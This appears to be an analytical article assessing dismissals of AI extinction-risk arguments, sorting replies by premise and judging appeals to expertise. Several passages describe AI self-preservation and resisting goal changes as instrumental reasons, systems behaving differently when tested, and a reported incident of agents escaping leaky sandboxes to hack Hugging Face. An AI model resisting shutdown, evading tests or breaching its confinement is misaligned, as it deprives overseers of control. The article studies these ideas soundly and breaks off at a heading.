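# "You don't understand how language models work": technical rebuttals to AI risk arguments, from "overpopulation on Mars" to "just next-token prediction"

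## The risk argument and what counts as answering it

Since about 2015, prominent researchers in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data, have repeatedly answered warnings about AI by saying that the people who give them do not understand the technology. The warnings are that AI could escape human control or even end the human species. At first the charge concerned AI in general. Then chatbots made language models famous (neural networks trained on text to predict what comes next), and the usual charge became that the people who give the warnings do not understand how language models work. Only some versions include a claim about machines that anyone could examine, and the rest offer just an opinion of the person giving the warning.

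Two replies from senior people at Facebook, less than a year apart, show the difference. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, had warned repeatedly that AI was on the brink of outsmarting people and could prove more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In May 2020 Jerome Pesenti, then Facebook's head of AI, said Musk "has no idea what he is talking about when he talks about AI" (Business Insider, *Facebook's head of AI says Elon Musk 'has no idea'*, 2020). Pesenti was criticizing Musk's knowledge of AI and made no claim about AI itself.

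In September 2019 Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador also attributed such fears to "a misunderstanding of AI", but they gave a reason in their Scientific American essay, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that animals evolved intelligence because it helped them survive and reproduce, and evolved a survival instinct along with it. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they did not need that instinct, and intelligence without it brings no urge to dominate anyone. A reader can test this argument without knowing who LeCun is, by asking whether anything other than evolution could give a machine a reason to keep itself running.

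### The five premises

People have stated the risk argument in many ways, and whether a reply answers it depends on the version. Most versions rely on something like the following.

1. Capability: people may build AI that plans better than they do.
2. Aims: such a system may pursue things its makers did not intend.
3. Conflict: most aims would give it reasons to resist anyone who tries to stop it.
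4. Control: the makers may fail to notice or correct this in time.
5. Timing: useful work on the problem must begin before such systems exist.

The first four premises lead to the conclusion that people may lose control of a system that works against them. The fifth turns this into a reason to act now. Since the argument claims only that these things may happen, a critic can answer it by showing that any one premise is improbable, but not by showing that catastrophe is uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each of the first four premises even odds, assuming that the ones before it hold. The chance of all four is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent. If a critic convinces that person that Conflict has only a 1 in 50 chance, the figure falls to 0.25 percent.

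Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave Aims and Conflict their best-known form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, restated both premises in his field's terms, as a problem with systems that make very good decisions in pursuit of a badly specified objective. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject, argued for Control and Timing in 2008, when he wrote that machine intelligence might improve too abruptly for anyone to correct it afterwards. The argument reached a much wider public through Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August, calling AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (quoted in The New York Times, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, 2018).

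Aims rests partly on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. Müller and Cannon explain the name by putting intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, so that every agent is a point on the plane. Their example is a chess computer, which can play better or worse while its goal stays the same. Bostrom notes that the thesis concerns only which combinations are logically possible, so we can't infer from it which goals a real system is likely to have.

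Russell gives a reason to expect trouble in practice. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* (2017) summarises his argument that the objective designers specify may fail to match human values, which are very hard to pin down. Russell adds that when an objective depends on only some of the things a system can affect, a system optimising it will often push the others to extremes. For example, a delivery planner scored only on speed loses no points for endangering vehicles or pedestrians to save a minute. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural network research, stated the premise in his praise for Russell's *Human Compatible*, where he wrote of machines "that do what we ask but not what we really intend".

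Conflict rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals favour the same instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help achieve something else. Bostrom argues that an agent with a goal some way in the future can often make success more likely if it is still around then. It therefore has a reason to preserve itself, whatever the goal is, even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its goals, because an agent with new goals will stop working for the old ones. Bostrom thinks this second reason is in a sense more basic for software, which can copy itself and need not care about any particular copy.

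He claims only that these reasons hold for a wide range of goals and situations, and that they make certain behaviour likely in many agents. He credits Stephen Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 about "basic drives" in advanced AI, but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that nobody says people have a drive to file tax returns, which they file because they would get into trouble if they didn't.

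Recent statements of Capability and Control are more specific. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the fear that AI will improve AI faster than people can understand or contain the process. Paul Christiano once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend) and joined its board in September 2026. He wrote that without better alignment, he expects people to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. He added that most people could die if that happens. The five premises do not cover this further step from lost control to mass death, which he presents as a possibility.

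In a 2015 interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, denied the premise about timing by comparing work on evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars.

### How a language model is made

None of these premises refers to language models, which could do little when Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing. One group of replies relies on the fact that the argument was developed without these models in mind, so it helps to know what the models are and how companies make them.

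Engineers split an enormous body of text into tokens, usually words or parts of words. The model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. After "She put the kettle on the" it might give "stove" 40 percent and "moon" almost nothing. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the token 50 percent and about 4.6 if it gave it 1 percent. An automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network so that the penalty would have been slightly smaller, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To produce text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

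This first stage, pre-training, produces a model that continues documents. Given a question, it may produce four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. In the next stage, fine-tuning, engineers continue training the model to predict the next token, but on a smaller set of texts that show the behaviour they want, such as requests followed by helpful answers.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole response, the response gets a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The task is no longer to predict a given text. The score may reflect the preferences of human raters or come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests.

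Developers can then use the finished model as an agent, a system that takes a series of actions to complete a task. Ordinary software finds commands in the model's output, such as a web search or a file edit, runs them, and adds the results to the text the model reads next. The model then produces another command, and the loop continues until the task is done or somebody stops it.

"It only predicts the next token" accurately describes how pre-training works, but whether that rules out any abilities is a separate question. Aims applies most clearly to the reinforcement learning stage, where developers pick a score to stand in for what they want and training favours whatever earns it. Conflict and Control become practical matters when an agent can run programs on real computers.

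### The test

We can sort replies to the risk argument by which premise they deny, what reason they give, and whether that reason would count if a stranger gave it. A reply engages the argument if it denies a premise, or the inference from the premises, and gives a reason that passes this last test. A reply whose reason fails the test is an appeal to technical standing. It rests on the speaker's expertise, or the critic's lack of it, and gives the listener nothing to check.

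The third question guards against assuming that experts have good reasons they haven't stated. It may seem unfair to experts, who often do know things they have no time to explain, but trusting unstated reasons works only if the reasons exist. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), a New Scientist essay, an AI researcher describes making this mistake. The researcher knew the arguments about power-seeking machines before 2012 and assumed that colleagues must have good grounds not to worry. After ten years in the field, the researcher had come to think the main grounds were cultural and historical. Several waves of hype had come to nothing, and most people in AI had stopped asking what would follow if they succeeded. This is one person's account of a profession, so it can't settle much.

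Pesenti's remark about Musk denies no premise and fails at the first question. It may still be true that Musk knows very little about AI, and that machines will never threaten anyone. In other posts that day, reproduced in The Next Web's *Facebook's head of AI thinks Elon Musk has no idea*, Pesenti called AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with a human's range of abilities) "a meaningless concept" and complained that talk of takeover distracts from real issues such as fairness. If he had argued for the first claim, it would count against Capability, though a defender could drop the term and speak only of systems that outplan people. The second claim is about priorities, and all five premises could be true even if fairness is urgent.

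LeCun and Zador engage the argument, because they deny Conflict for a reason that doesn't depend on who gives it. But their essay has an obvious gap. Seven years earlier, Bostrom had allowed that an artificial agent might place no value on its own survival, and argued that survival would be useful to it anyway. LeCun and Zador argue only that AI need not have a survival instinct, and don't address whether survival would be useful to it. They also write that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it", which is close to Bostrom's view, except that by writing "we set" they assume Aims is false.

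Others have challenged Conflict more precisely. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines mathematical results that purport to show that capable agents will tend to seek power, and argues, without appealing to anyone's credentials, that the leading ones face five challenges.

The test applies to the worried side as well. In July 2017, Mark Zuckerberg called doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that "his understanding of the subject is limited", as Brown reported in *Elon Musk Slams Mark Zuckerberg's 'Limited' Understanding of A.I*. Pesenti used the same kind of reply against the worried side three years later.

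Many replies mix different kinds of objection, which are best assessed separately. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told WBUR (2016) that people outside AI had misinterpreted it, which on its own is an appeal to standing. He then explained that when a person does something well, others can fairly judge what else that person can do, but a machine's performance may not carry over to other tasks. A chess program on a phone can beat any grandmaster and still be unable to coach a beginner. This argument doesn't depend on Brooks's standing. It counts against inferring Capability from a single impressive feat, but leaves open whether machines with broader skills will be developed.

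LeCun mixed insult and argument more sharply in an October 2026 interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He called Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, "completely deluded". He also discussed an incident that July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do", which is an objection to Aims. His objection to Control was that such incidents are entirely preventable, and that the sandboxes meant to confine the agents were "leaky and horribly designed". The first objection is weaker than it seems, because a machine that does what people ask and not what they intend is what Bengio's line describes. The second can be compared with a 2016 post by LeCun, reproduced in Muehlhauser (2016), *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, which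 said that a takeover would require "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes". By his own account, a leading company has since made at least one of them. A leaky sandbox is a long way from a takeover, and he can fairly answer that the conjunction is still missing, but Control is only the claim that makers may fail.

A critic can also grant several premises and dispute what follows from them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus discusses Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee who wrote in September 2026 that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts Coxon's account of what his colleagues think but doubts that technical staff know much about how the wider world works. That doubt is itself an appeal to standing, this time against engineers, but Marcus's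 main objection doesn't depend on it. He expects superintelligent machines eventually, sees no sign that machines want to take over now or soon, and asks how motive and intelligence together would lead to the death of every human being. He writes that he has never seen a sophisticated answer. His question concerns the step from lost control to extinction, so someone who fears only the loss of control could leave it unanswered.

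## What a speaker's technical standing can show

Marcus doubts that engineers know enough about the wider world, but the more common complaint is that the people giving the warnings don't know enough engineering. The full argument is roughly as follows.

1. The speaker knows how these systems work.
2. The person giving the warning does not.
3. Knowing how the systems work settles whether they are dangerous.
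4. So nobody needs to take the warning seriously.

People who argue this way usually state only the second line and leave listeners to infer the rest. The first line tends to be true. LeCun, for example, surely has more technical knowledge than Musk. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. It isn't obvious how far such knowledge reaches, though, because people can know exactly how engineers train a model without knowing what the trained model computes. The second line is true of only some worried people.

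The argument depends mostly on its third line, which people rarely defend. A chemist may know how a pesticide kills insects without knowing how much of it farmers will spill into rivers. Likewise, whether AI is dangerous depends partly on how the systems work, but also on what companies train them to do and whether anyone would switch them off in time.

If the third line were true, the second would be unnecessary, because the speaker would know the answer regardless of what anyone else knew. A more plausible version is that knowing how the systems work helps a person judge whether they are dangerous. In that case the speaker's opinion should count for more than the other person's, but the other person's argument remains unanswered, because an ignorant person can repeat a good argument. Even if Musk had misunderstood the Bostrom book he recommended, its arguments would be no weaker.

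### When expert opinion is evidence

An expert's opinion can still count for a lot. People drive over bridges because engineers say the bridges will hold, and few drivers could check the calculations. The engineers' word is valuable because they probably wouldn't say the same about a bad bridge.

Experts usually become reliable in this way through feedback. A weather forecaster finds out within a day or so whether a forecast was right, and over the years learns which conditions are hard to predict. Machine learning researchers constantly find out, often within hours, whether a change to a training method has improved a model. They get no feedback on whether a system far more capable than its makers would let them correct it, because nobody has built one. Incidents like the Hugging Face attack provide a little feedback about today's agents, though experts disagree about what to learn from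 it.

How much an expert's opinion should change an estimate depends on how reliable the expert is. In a made-up example, someone puts the chance of serious danger at 50 percent, then hears from an expert who is right about such questions three times in four. If the expert says there is no danger, the chance falls to 25 percent. If a second, equally reliable expert has independently concluded that there is danger, it returns to 50, and a third who independently agrees with the second raises it to 75. If the experts are right only half the time, as they would be by guessing, the estimate stays at 50 however many of them speak.

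Agreement among experts therefore matters too, and LeCun has claimed it. In a post that Weiss quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum, LeCun wrote that "almost everyone thinks making superhuman AI safe is eminently doable". He added that doing it imperfectly would bring a risk worth taking, like driving or flying. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports that between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers surveyed, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, a far higher risk than people accept when they drive or fly.

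An engineer's knowledge probably helps most with the Aims premise, since people who train systems to earn a score often find that a system has earned it in a way they didn't want. It also helps with Capability, at least for systems like today's, because an engineer can say what a present model fails at and often why. Methods that nobody has invented yet are harder to judge. That uncertainty also affects Timing, which additionally requires an estimate of how long the safety work will take.

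The argument about conflict is mostly about means and ends. A philosopher or economist can judge as well as a programmer whether staying switched on would help a machine reach its goal. The programmer can also say whether real systems pursue goals in a way that makes the argument apply to them.

Controlling AI depends partly on engineering, such as whether a sandbox leaks, and partly on how companies behave. In a post from the spring of 2023, LeCun wrote that the worst that could happen was that people would fail to make such systems safe "and we won't deploy them". That amounts to a prediction that every company able to build a dangerous system would notice the danger and hold the system back, even with a rival about to release one. LeCun had led a large company's AI research for years, so he knew something about how companies behave, but his Turing Award was for deep learning research.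 Futurism quotes a related argument of his, that AI isn't "some natural phenomenon beyond our control" because people have agency in what they build. They do, but people also have agency over carbon emissions, and having agency doesn't guarantee control.

The further claim that losing control of AI would lead to mass death raises questions about weapons, disease and politics. Training in machine learning gives little help with those.

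### LeCun and Yudkowsky, April 2023

LeCun made one of the bluntest versions of the charge on Twitter on 2 April 2023, less than two weeks after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. In the post, which DailyAI reproduces, he wrote that the "only" reason people were "hyperventilating about AI risk" was the myth of the "hard take-off", the idea that humanity is doomed the minute someone turns on a superintelligent system. He called this idea "preposterously stupid and based on a *complete* misunderstanding of how everything works".

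We can't check an argument against "how everything works", but we can check the claim made with the word "only", and it is false. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument did depend on an abrupt jump in ability, but Russell's worry about badly specified objectives does not depend on speed. Neither does the worry about control, since makers could lose control of a system over ten years if the economy came to rely on it in that time. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and one of the people whose warnings LeCun objected to, has said he expects gradual progress, as DailyAI also notes.

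LeCun gave a better reason in another post. He wrote that engineers develop every new technology by making a prototype, trying it on a small scale, fixing the problems and only then deploying it widely. This argument counts against Control no matter who makes it, as long as the dangerous faults show up during the small trials. A faulty aircraft wing bends the same way whether or not an inspector is there, but many people who worry about capable AI think that a system that can recognise a test might act differently during one.

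Later that month LeCun argued on Twitter with Yudkowsky, who has no university degree. LeCun told him that nobody becomes a scientist without learning how "to avoid deluding yourself into believing false things". He wrote that people learn this by doing a PhD, getting their research past an advisor and getting their publications through peer review.

The remark has some merit, since advisors and reviewers catch many mistakes, and a person who has never had to satisfy a hostile reviewer has missed some useful correction. But peer review tests particular pieces of work, and no reviewer had checked LeCun's posts about take-off or Yudkowsky's replies. The remark also can't explain why Russell and Bengio, who have doctorates and long records of reviewed papers, were worried too.

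In the same exchange LeCun did engage the argument, saying that people already have experience of keeping superhuman entities in line, since corporations are superhuman and the law governs them. He had told Axios something similar when his employer was still called Facebook. In that interview, which The Mary Sue quotes, he said that most companies just maximise profits, but that society has "all sorts of rules and laws to prevent our economy from going haywire" and "it will be the same thing for AI". The Mary Sue objected that maximising profits can itself do plenty of harm.

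This reply is an argument against Control that doesn't depend on LeCun's credentials. A company can design and manufacture a modern computer chip, which no single person could do, yet a court can still fine that company or order its breakup.

Yudkowsky answered that companies aren't superhuman in the way that matters. He granted that all of Meta's employees, armed with spears, could overrun one defender with a spear, but thought that people's thinking adds up much less well than their fighting. His example was the chess game in which the champion Garry Kasparov beat a large team from around the world. It wasn't clear to him that everyone at Meta put together exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann "for brilliance in every dimension".

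Chess suits Yudkowsky's case unusually well, because a team gets one move at a time however many players it has. Companies can divide up most of their work, and ten thousand programmers can write ten thousand pieces of software at once. LeCun is therefore right that companies can get far more done than any individual, though Yudkowsky is right that this is mainly a matter of quantity. When the law has to deal with cleverness, as it does with tax avoidance, the people writing the rules tend to respond late even though they are about as clever as the people avoiding them. Courts also control a company through its staff, who fear prison and sometimes talk to journalists, and it is hard to say who would play that part inside an AI system. Companies have escaped control before. The East India Company ruled large parts of India with its own army for about a century before the British government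 took over.

These objections weaken LeCun's comparison but don't refute it. The law did eventually catch up with companies, and it might catch up with AI systems too if they turn out to resemble firms, which can do more than any one person but depend on many people. LeCun had no technical advantage over Yudkowsky on this question, because a machine learning PhD doesn't cover corporate law. Anyone who ignored arguments from outside a speaker's field would therefore have had to ignore LeCun's best argument.

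### After Hinton and Bengio

That spring LeCun also told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a discussion on Facebook, that he thought neither Bengio nor Hinton believed AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson replied that Bengio had signed the letter calling for a pause, and that Hinton had called it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity.

In May Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers, and said it wasn't clear to him "that we can solve this problem". Later that month Bengio published an essay on how rogue AI systems might arise. A video script by jai, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts both events. Hinton and Bengio were two of the three people who had shared the Turing Award, so it was no longer plausible that such warnings came only from people who misunderstood the technology.

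LeCun's dismissals of the warnings became no less confident after this, although we might expect them to have done so if ignorance had been the main reason for dismissal. By July he was calling fears of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous", according to AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). He also kept making technical arguments, especially about the limits of language models, but much of the public reply now concerned why people gave the warnings and whether they were in any state to judge.

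The main explanation offered that autumn was money. On 29 October 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture, which means getting the government to write rules that suit the companies it regulates. Ng told The Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Hassabis said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture.

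A motive can be a good reason to discount someone's word. If a company would call AI dangerous whether or not it was, its warning alone is not evidence of danger, and we should ignore it unless the company gives reasons, which we can examine directly. Motives also don't show whether a danger is real. Fires, for example, are a real danger even though companies that sell fire doors have a motive to talk about them.

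Hinton didn't fit the explanation anyway. On 31 October he wrote that Ng was treating the risk of extinction as a big-tech conspiracy, and pointed out that he had left Google so that he "could speak freely about the existential threat". LeCun made a different complaint in his posts, that Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to the lobbyists and "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to put AI research under lock and key. He was objecting to the effects of their warnings, but the warnings could have those effects and still be correct.

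Anyone who discounts opinions because of the speaker's motives would also have to discount LeCun's, though his motives don't make his arguments any worse. Meta, where he worked, released its models openly and stood to lose from restrictions on doing so. On the same day as Hinton's post, LeCun praised "at least *one* Big Tech company" for open-sourcing its models and "not lying about AI existential risk". He has since left to run AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models. Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, a column about his October 2026 interview with Fortune, remarks that he is a competitor as well as a "godfather" of AI.

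The motive explanation returned in September 2026, when company heads were again publicly warning about AI. Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the AI centre at the Swiss university EPFL, saw their warnings as publicity more than science, according to Watson's *«L'IA ne va pas nous tuer»*. He also complained that the companies had offered no concrete evidence, and said that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its models' safeguards to test how well they could attack, then acted surprised by the results. Those two complaints would matter regardless of who made them or whether the companies had a financial interest. Columbia Journalism Review describes a related suspicion that industry leaders exaggerate the threat because it makes them look powerful and responsible.

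Other replies concerned worried people's state of mind. In The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, LeCun speaks of "apocalyptic cults" and says prophecies of doom leave many people feeling helpless. He had already accused Yudkowsky of scaremongering in their April exchange. Yudkowsky answered that LeCun, by working for Facebook, had contributed to many cases of teenage depression. Both may have been right about the harm, but neither point helps anyone decide whether AI is dangerous.

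LeCun was still replying this way in September 2026. Speaking at the Paris university Sciences Po, he said Amodei's call for a slowdown was partly a way of wrapping oneself in ethics, and spoke of "un énorme complexe de supériorité" (an enormous superiority complex). Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) reports that he also brought up Anthropic's early funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation linked to the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. He made these remarks before arguing that language models are too limited to threaten humanity, which is an objection to Capability.

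In the Fortune interview LeCun called Amodei delusional, but also honest, as Perfil notes. This fits poorly with his 2023 accusation that Amodei was exaggerating the danger to win favourable rules, since someone who does that is not just sincerely mistaken. LeCun may have changed his mind about Amodei, or he may think that a sincere person can also lobby. Either way, he has changed his explanation of why Amodei gives warnings but not his verdict on them, which suggests that the verdict never depended on the explanation.

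Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, calls extinction by AI a "made-up risk" that exists mainly because of science fiction (*Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, a conversation with Mounk). That may explain why the fear is popular, but Bostrom's and Russell's arguments don't rely on any film. Mounk complicates this by mentioning that AI systems train on science fiction too, and some people think they may learn from its plots how machines are supposed to behave. Kaplan also says that he can't rule the danger out but would rank it with aliens landing tomorrow. That estimate of how likely the danger is would need its own reasons, separate from his account of where the fear came from.

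### Jordan and the wrong specialism

Michael I. Jordan, an emeritus professor at Berkeley and a pioneer of machine learning, now works at Inria, France's national institute for computer science. *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), his interview published in Libération on 4 October 2026, includes arguments about AI and objections to the speakers' standing and motives. Cerf, the interviewer, asked whether Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic reflected a real concern among young researchers.

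Jordan said that it didn't reflect one among researchers, only among young people at the AI companies. "Many of them aren't really engineers", he said, describing them as coming from philosophy, the humanities and other disciplines. He called them naive 25-year-olds who had never worked at large companies that develop real products with discipline. In his view, those who resign know they will attract attention, and they keep their stock options while claiming to give up money.

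The description only partly fits Coxon. Senioractu's *L'IA pourrait nous tuer, dit un lanceur d'alerte* describes him as a 27-year-old Cambridge mathematician and former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist who worked at OpenAI before Anthropic. He doesn't come from the humanities, and he worked at two companies whose products people use worldwide. But a mathematician isn't an engineer, and Jordan said "many", so one exception doesn't refute him. Marcus, by contrast, doubts that technical people like Coxon know enough about non-technical subjects.

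Jordan cannot call Hinton a naive 25-year-old from the humanities, so he objects instead that Hinton has never created a company offering real services to real people. But Hinton worked for years at Google, so he would pass the test that Jordan applies to the young employees. Jordan treats Bengio more gently, on the grounds that Bengio works directly on safety. These standards would be easier to take seriously if Jordan applied the same one to everybody. Experience with products teaches people about testing and repair, which matters for Control, but it is hard to see what it would teach them about Conflict.

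Jordan's arguments about AI are better than this. In his summary, Hinton argues that people have worked out how the brain works, so they can reproduce it in silicon and copy it as often as they like. Combining what all the copies learn would then produce a kind of exponential growth that ends in superintelligence. Jordan says that "none of the steps in this argument is credible".

That is too strong as stated. Engineers can copy a trained network as easily as any other file. They also routinely combine what copies learn, by running many copies of a model on different data during training and averaging the adjustments. Jordan knows this far better than most people, so he presumably means the other steps. It is very doubtful that we understand the brain or that pooled learning would lead to runaway growth. But Capability requires neither claim, because a system that plans better than people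 needn't resemble a brain or improve explosively.

Jordan makes a more interesting objection in a lecture summary he wrote for the Collège de France, which doesn't mention anyone's credentials. He argues that much of human intelligence is "social and cultural in origin", and that progress requires combining computation with economic ideas such as markets, incentives and contracts. If he is right, making a single machine larger may produce less than some people fear. A worried reader could reply that AI systems can also form groups, and that, by Mounk's account, many agents coordinated in real time in the Hugging Face incident.

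Jordan blames that incident mainly on "bad engineering practices". He says chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. He adds that OpenAI ran "rather stupid experiments", letting its agents act freely and encouraging them. This is a serious objection to citing the attack as evidence that machines form hostile aims of their own.

It is much less reassuring about Control. Jordan attributes the bad practices to the science-fiction dreams of Silicon Valley libertarians and to the companies' belief that the Chinese must be doing the same. Neither is likely to disappear soon, and he predicts that "there will be other episodes". Someone arguing that the makers of AI may fail to keep it under control could use his explanation almost unchanged.

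### Credentials on the worried side

People worried about AI risk also appeal to technical standing, as Musk did in 2017 when he called Zuckerberg's understanding limited. In May 2024, Musk and LeCun argued after LeCun responded to a job advertisement from Musk's company xAI by listing reasons not to work for him, including Musk's claim that the work "will kill everyone and must be stopped or paused". Musk said that LeCun, who was still at Meta, was "just following orders", and LeCun replied, "You don't seem to understand how research works".

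Musk then asked what science LeCun had done recently. Gizmodo (2024) reports that LeCun linked to a list of more than 80 technical papers published since January 2022, and that Musk answered, "That's nothing, you're going soft." Publishing nearly three papers a month is good evidence that LeCun was an active scientist, which was the point in dispute. The remark about understanding concerned how research works inside a company, and neither man gave a reason to think AI would or wouldn't kill anyone.

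Max Tegmark, a physicist who has campaigned on AI risk, also appealed to people's standing, but in their favor. On 29 October 2023, in a post that DailyAI reproduces, he asked LeCun for "arguments rather than acronyms". He said that snark and lobbying couldn't refute the arguments of "Turing, Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Altman, Hassabis & Amodei", but he didn't state any of those arguments. Three of the seven people he named run AI companies, and LeCun made his accusation of lobbying in his reply to Tegmark. The video script by jai first compares the Turing Award to the Nobel Prize, then reports that two Turing Award winners are worried.

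Hinton's concern alone refutes the claim that only people who don't understand the technology worry about it. But a list of worried experts can't show that AI is dangerous. LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and he disagrees with them about the danger. Even if he came to agree, all three would still have won the award for making neural networks work, which is a different skill from predicting what a superhuman one would do.

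## "Overpopulation on Mars": the claim that the danger is too distant

Some researchers grant that AI might become dangerous one day, but think the danger is too distant to be worth working on now. Andrew Ng made the best-known version of this argument in February 2015, when he compared the danger to overpopulation on Mars in an interview with the news site Fusion (later Splinter). Ng was chief scientist at Baidu, and had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google. The reporter contrasted him with Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, describing those two as "not intimately familiar with today's technologies".

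Ng didn't put it that way, though he did speak "for those of us shipping AI technology", a mild appeal to standing. He said he saw no realistic path from the software they were writing to software that turns evil. The reporter asked whether he foresaw sentient AI if computers kept improving for another 40 years. Ng replied that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and ideas. Programs that translated between English and Chinese had trained on nearly all the text available in both languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. They still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it, so people must learn in a very different way. As Splinter's reporter noted, this didn't answer the question. Ng had explained what AI lacked in 2015 without saying how long it would take to find it.

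Anyone can check Ng's translation example, and it does show that the methods of 2015 learned inefficiently. But a machine that needs a thousand times as much text as a person may still translate better if it has enough text. It is also very hard to predict when a missing idea will arrive. Ng was right that the field needed new ideas, and an important one came two years later. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a paper about machine translation.

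After the translation example, Ng turned to Mars. He said that in hundreds of years people might have settled the planet and be dying of pollution there, and someone might ask how he could not care about them, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He said some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't know. That was too far away for him to see how to work on it, and he worried more about jobs.

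### The shorter versions

Ng dropped most of this as he repeated the remark. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports him telling a San Francisco conference that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". He still accepted that robots might one day be intelligent enough to worry about, and he didn't object to people starting committees on the subject, but he didn't want to be on one. In a Stanford talk a year later, summarised by Lynch (2017), he said that there was no clear path to sentient AI and that hype about evil AI was being used to "whitewash" the more serious problem of job losses.

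Neither report includes the translation example or the point about productive work. Both are journalists' summaries, so Ng may have said more. Still, in 2015 he was explaining why he didn't work on the problem himself, and a person can have good reasons for that and still be glad that others do. The later versions suggest that nobody should worry about the problem.

### What the remark claims

In his remarks from these years, Ng claimed that dangerous AI was centuries away, that nobody could do useful work on the problem yet, that talking about it distracted from present harms, and that AI would have to become sentient to be dangerous.

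Only the claim about useful work directly denies Timing, the premise that useful work must begin before such systems exist. If Ng is right, the other four premises could be true and researchers still couldn't do anything useful about the danger today. A commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a 2015 discussion on the forum LessWrong ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI), defended Ng's statement that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. This seemed accurate to the commenter even for someone who had looked into the problem.

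A distant danger is compatible with Timing, because the problem could take even longer to solve. Rahtz (2017), in *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?*, criticized a report to the US Department of Defense by JASON, a group of scientific advisers, for confusing how far away the danger is with whether there is enough time to prepare. JASON called the supposed existential threats from AI "at best uninformed" and said there were no signs of a revolution in AGI. Rahtz replied that the concern had never depended on AGI being close, and that the people who raised it thought the danger serious enough to prepare for even though AGI was probably a long way away. In the LessWrong discussion, another commenter said Yudkowsky's research institute held a similar view, that nobody should be confident there is enough time because nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive.

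The claim about distraction concerns priorities, like Pesenti's complaint about fairness, and denies none of the premises. It is also less convincing now, because Ng, who advised people in 2017 to worry about jobs instead of killer robots, considers both worries overblown. In October 2026, according to NDTV's *Keep Learning New Skills, Jobs Will be There*, he said that businesses had hyped up an "AI job apocalypse" to look powerful or get attention. He may have good reasons for changing his emphasis. NDTV cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that American software job postings rose by nearly 15 percent between February 2025 and June 2026, although senior roles made up 71 percent of the increase.

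None of the main arguments for risk requires sentience. Bostrom's argument needs a system that plans towards a goal, and a chess program does that without feeling anything. Ng may have been answering newspaper stories about killer robots more than anything Bostrom wrote. In another version of the remark from 2015, which a blogger quotes in *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023), he begins by saying there is "a big difference between intelligence and sentience". That is true, but it supports the case for worry at least as much as Ng's. If machines can become intelligent without becoming sentient, the lack of any path to sentience is no protection against what an intelligent machine might do.

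### Russell's reply

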